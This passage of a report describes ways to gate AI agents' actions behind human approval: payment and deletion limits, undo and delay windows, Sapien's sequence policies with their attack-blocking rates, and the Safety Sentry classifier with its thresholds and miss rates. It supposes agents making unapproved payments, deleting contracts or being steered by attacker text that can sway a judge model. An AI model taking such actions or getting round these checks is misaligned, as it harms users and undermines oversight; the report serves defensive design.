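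This would catch the mistake, but someone would have to record a purpose for each email. The software would also have to know the purpose of each new message, which a model would usually have to infer from the user's request in a general office assistant. *Privacy Conductor* mentions earlier work that expressed privacy norms from legislation as logical formulas. That helps where a law states the norm, but many of an office's norms are unwritten. Shim and colleagues also note that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking and why.

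### Limits, undo and delay

A limit on amount or scope is simple to enforce. An agent might be allowed to make payments of up to $50, or delete up to ten files in one folder, without approval. The software also needs to limit the total, because 30 payments of $50 add up to $1,500. With a weekly limit of $200, a mistake or an attack can't cost more than that each week unless someone approves it. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting limits, with a sandbox around each process and outer layers that restrict network access, the rate of calls and the overall budget.

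Limits cap the damage but do not detect errors, so a $40 payment to the wrong person would still go through. They work best when the user can easily absorb the largest possible loss.

An action that can be undone may not need prior approval. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before every destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions in outside systems, which the agent's software cannot restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that very few systems can undo outside effects such as payments.

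Even a complete backup may not be enough to undo an agent's action without losing later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit after a second edit to the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in every test. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone else to resolve. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row added later.

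Software can also delay an action, for example by holding an email for ten minutes so that Alex can cancel it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) includes cancellation windows among its recovery measures, but warns that people need to consider an action's consequences as well as the command. For instance, restoring a local file does not withdraw a version the agent has already released. A delay helps only if someone checks in time, so it offers little protection for tasks that run overnight.

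### Rules over sequences of actions

Rules about the order of tool calls can catch some mistakes that labels miss. In Sapien, a language model writes a policy for each task after reading only the user's request and the tool descriptions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the list of invoices before paying. It may pay only Acme, and the amount must match an invoice it has read. If the invoice is for $150, the software blocks a payment of $1,500, whether an attack or a misplaced digit caused the error.

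*MENTOR* (2026) similarly combines rules about order with limits on arguments, and can require certain steps before the agent finishes. Costa and colleagues say an agent could easily check such rules together with labels.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. Its policies ruled out 93.2–95.2% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 82.7–86.8% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 64.6%, against 32.4% for the list. Without attacks, the restricted agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent. The tests did not measure how many honest mistakes the policies catch.

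When a call breaks the policy, Sapien sends the agent an explanation instead of asking the user. This reduces the number of approvals, but an error in the policy can prevent the agent from finishing. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury". A vague request produces a loose policy, so the policy for "Clean up my files" might permit deleting the contracts.

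### Safety Sentry

Another option is a model that judges each action and can do more than allow or block it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It reads the user's task, the previous steps, the proposed action and any notes about the user's preferences. The training labels follow fourteen patterns:

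| Decision | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Execute | Reading; one limited change; an action whose target an earlier step has made clear; a routine change such as renaming |
| Ask | Missing detail; unclear authority; irreversible action with a high impact; ambiguous target; unchecked assumption about the current state |
| Refuse | Leaking internal data; tampering with audit records; stealing credentials; targeting a person; disrupting a service |

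The model gives each decision a probability, written p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refusing is the most likely decision, the software refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. If q is lower, it asks. Suppose p_E is 0.6, p_A is 0.3 and p_R is 0.1. Then q is about 0.67, so the software asks if τ is 0.68 and executes if τ is 0.65. A company can therefore make the agent more cautious without retraining the model. The best balance between the two kinds of error came at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

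Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,436 actions from services and benchmarks it had trained on, and on a separate email service it had not seen:

| Measure | Familiar sources | New email service |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.02% | 85.35% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.05% | 16.49% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 4.96% | 7.69% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.68% | 93.55% |

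Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, got 72.70% of decisions right on the familiar sources and 80.81% on the email service. Safety Sentry's lead was larger on the familiar sources, probably partly because it was the only model trained on labels from the same annotation process. The email result is a better guide to a new workplace, although it covers only 198 actions. Two language models assigned the labels, and the researchers checked the whole test set.

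Safety Sentry can also take a user's preferences into account. When a note about the user changed the correct decision, it was right 87.0% of the time. In a separate test with contradictory or outdated notes, it was right 81.0% of the time.

This kind of judgment covers situations that are hard to describe in a fixed rule, such as an agent closing a support ticket without checking that anyone has solved the problem. But with a miss rate of 4.96%, the chance of missing at least one of 20 actions that need approval is about 64% if the errors are independent. A fixed rule that requires approval for payments over $50 will catch every one as long as the software reads the amount correctly. Like Magentic-UI's judge, Safety Sentry also reads earlier steps that may contain an attacker's text. That text could influence its judgment, but it can't change whether a $1,500 payment exceeds the $50 limit.

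The fourteen patterns also omit two of the problems described above, distorted summaries and disclosures to a permitted reader for the wrong purpose. A company would need to add examples of both.

### One rule applied to five actions

These methods can work together. The following rule is an illustration, not a tested design:

1. If an action sends data, ask unless everyone who can observe it may read the data. A trusted context does not override this check.
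2. If an action affects anything beyond a message to the user, ask unless trusted information determined the choice of action and its key details, such as the recipient, amount or file.
3. Ask before any public post, any action over a set limit, and any deletion the software cannot reverse.
4. Let a model request approval for other doubtful actions, but never let it cancel a request from the first three steps.

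The table applies the rule to Alex's assistant, with limits of $50 per payment and $200 per week:

| Action | Goes ahead without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Note to Alex | A plain-text summary of the morning's mail | The same summary with an image from an outside website (step 1) |
| Email to a colleague | A note to Priya about Thursday's meeting, at the start of a session | The sales figures to Marco (step 1); the surgery in the letter to Nadia, if the model notices it (step 4) |
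| Public post | None | Every post (step 3) |
| Payment | $40 that Alex requested, to an account on the company's supplier list | $1,500 to the same account (step 3); $40 to an account number from a stranger's email (step 2) |
| File deletion | A private draft that Alex named and the software has backed up | Signed contracts with no backup (step 3) |

Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so a strict rule about irreversible effects would require approval for every email. This rule lets the assistant send private messages without approval if they pass the first two steps and the model flags no doubt. Alex avoids many approvals but accepts that the assistant will occasionally send Priya the wrong meeting time.

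Labels do not reduce the number of approval requests for public posts, but the software can use them to tell Alex whether the draft draws on private data or a stranger's text. A company whose coding agent posts dozens of routine comments a day might exempt one public repository from approval and accept that some comments will be wrong.

Payments are harder because most invoices come from outside the company. Under step 2, Alex would have to approve even a $12 bill if the amount came from a supplier's email. The company could waive that approval when the amount is within the limits and the account is on its supplier list. A dishonest supplier could then overcharge, but by no more than $200 a week.

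A backup of deleted files has to last until Alex is likely to notice a mistake. If the assistant deletes the wrong private folder, it notifies Alex, who can restore the folder. But if Alex is deleting a file because the company must no longer keep the data, there can be no backup, so the deletion needs approval beforehand.

The fourth step could bring back many needless approval requests. At Safety Sentry's error rate on the new email service, the model would interrupt about one in six actions that should go ahead. The company could lower the threshold, or use the model only for ambiguous requests and for messages that draw on sensitive records such as health or pay. If the model then missed something, the first three steps would still apply.
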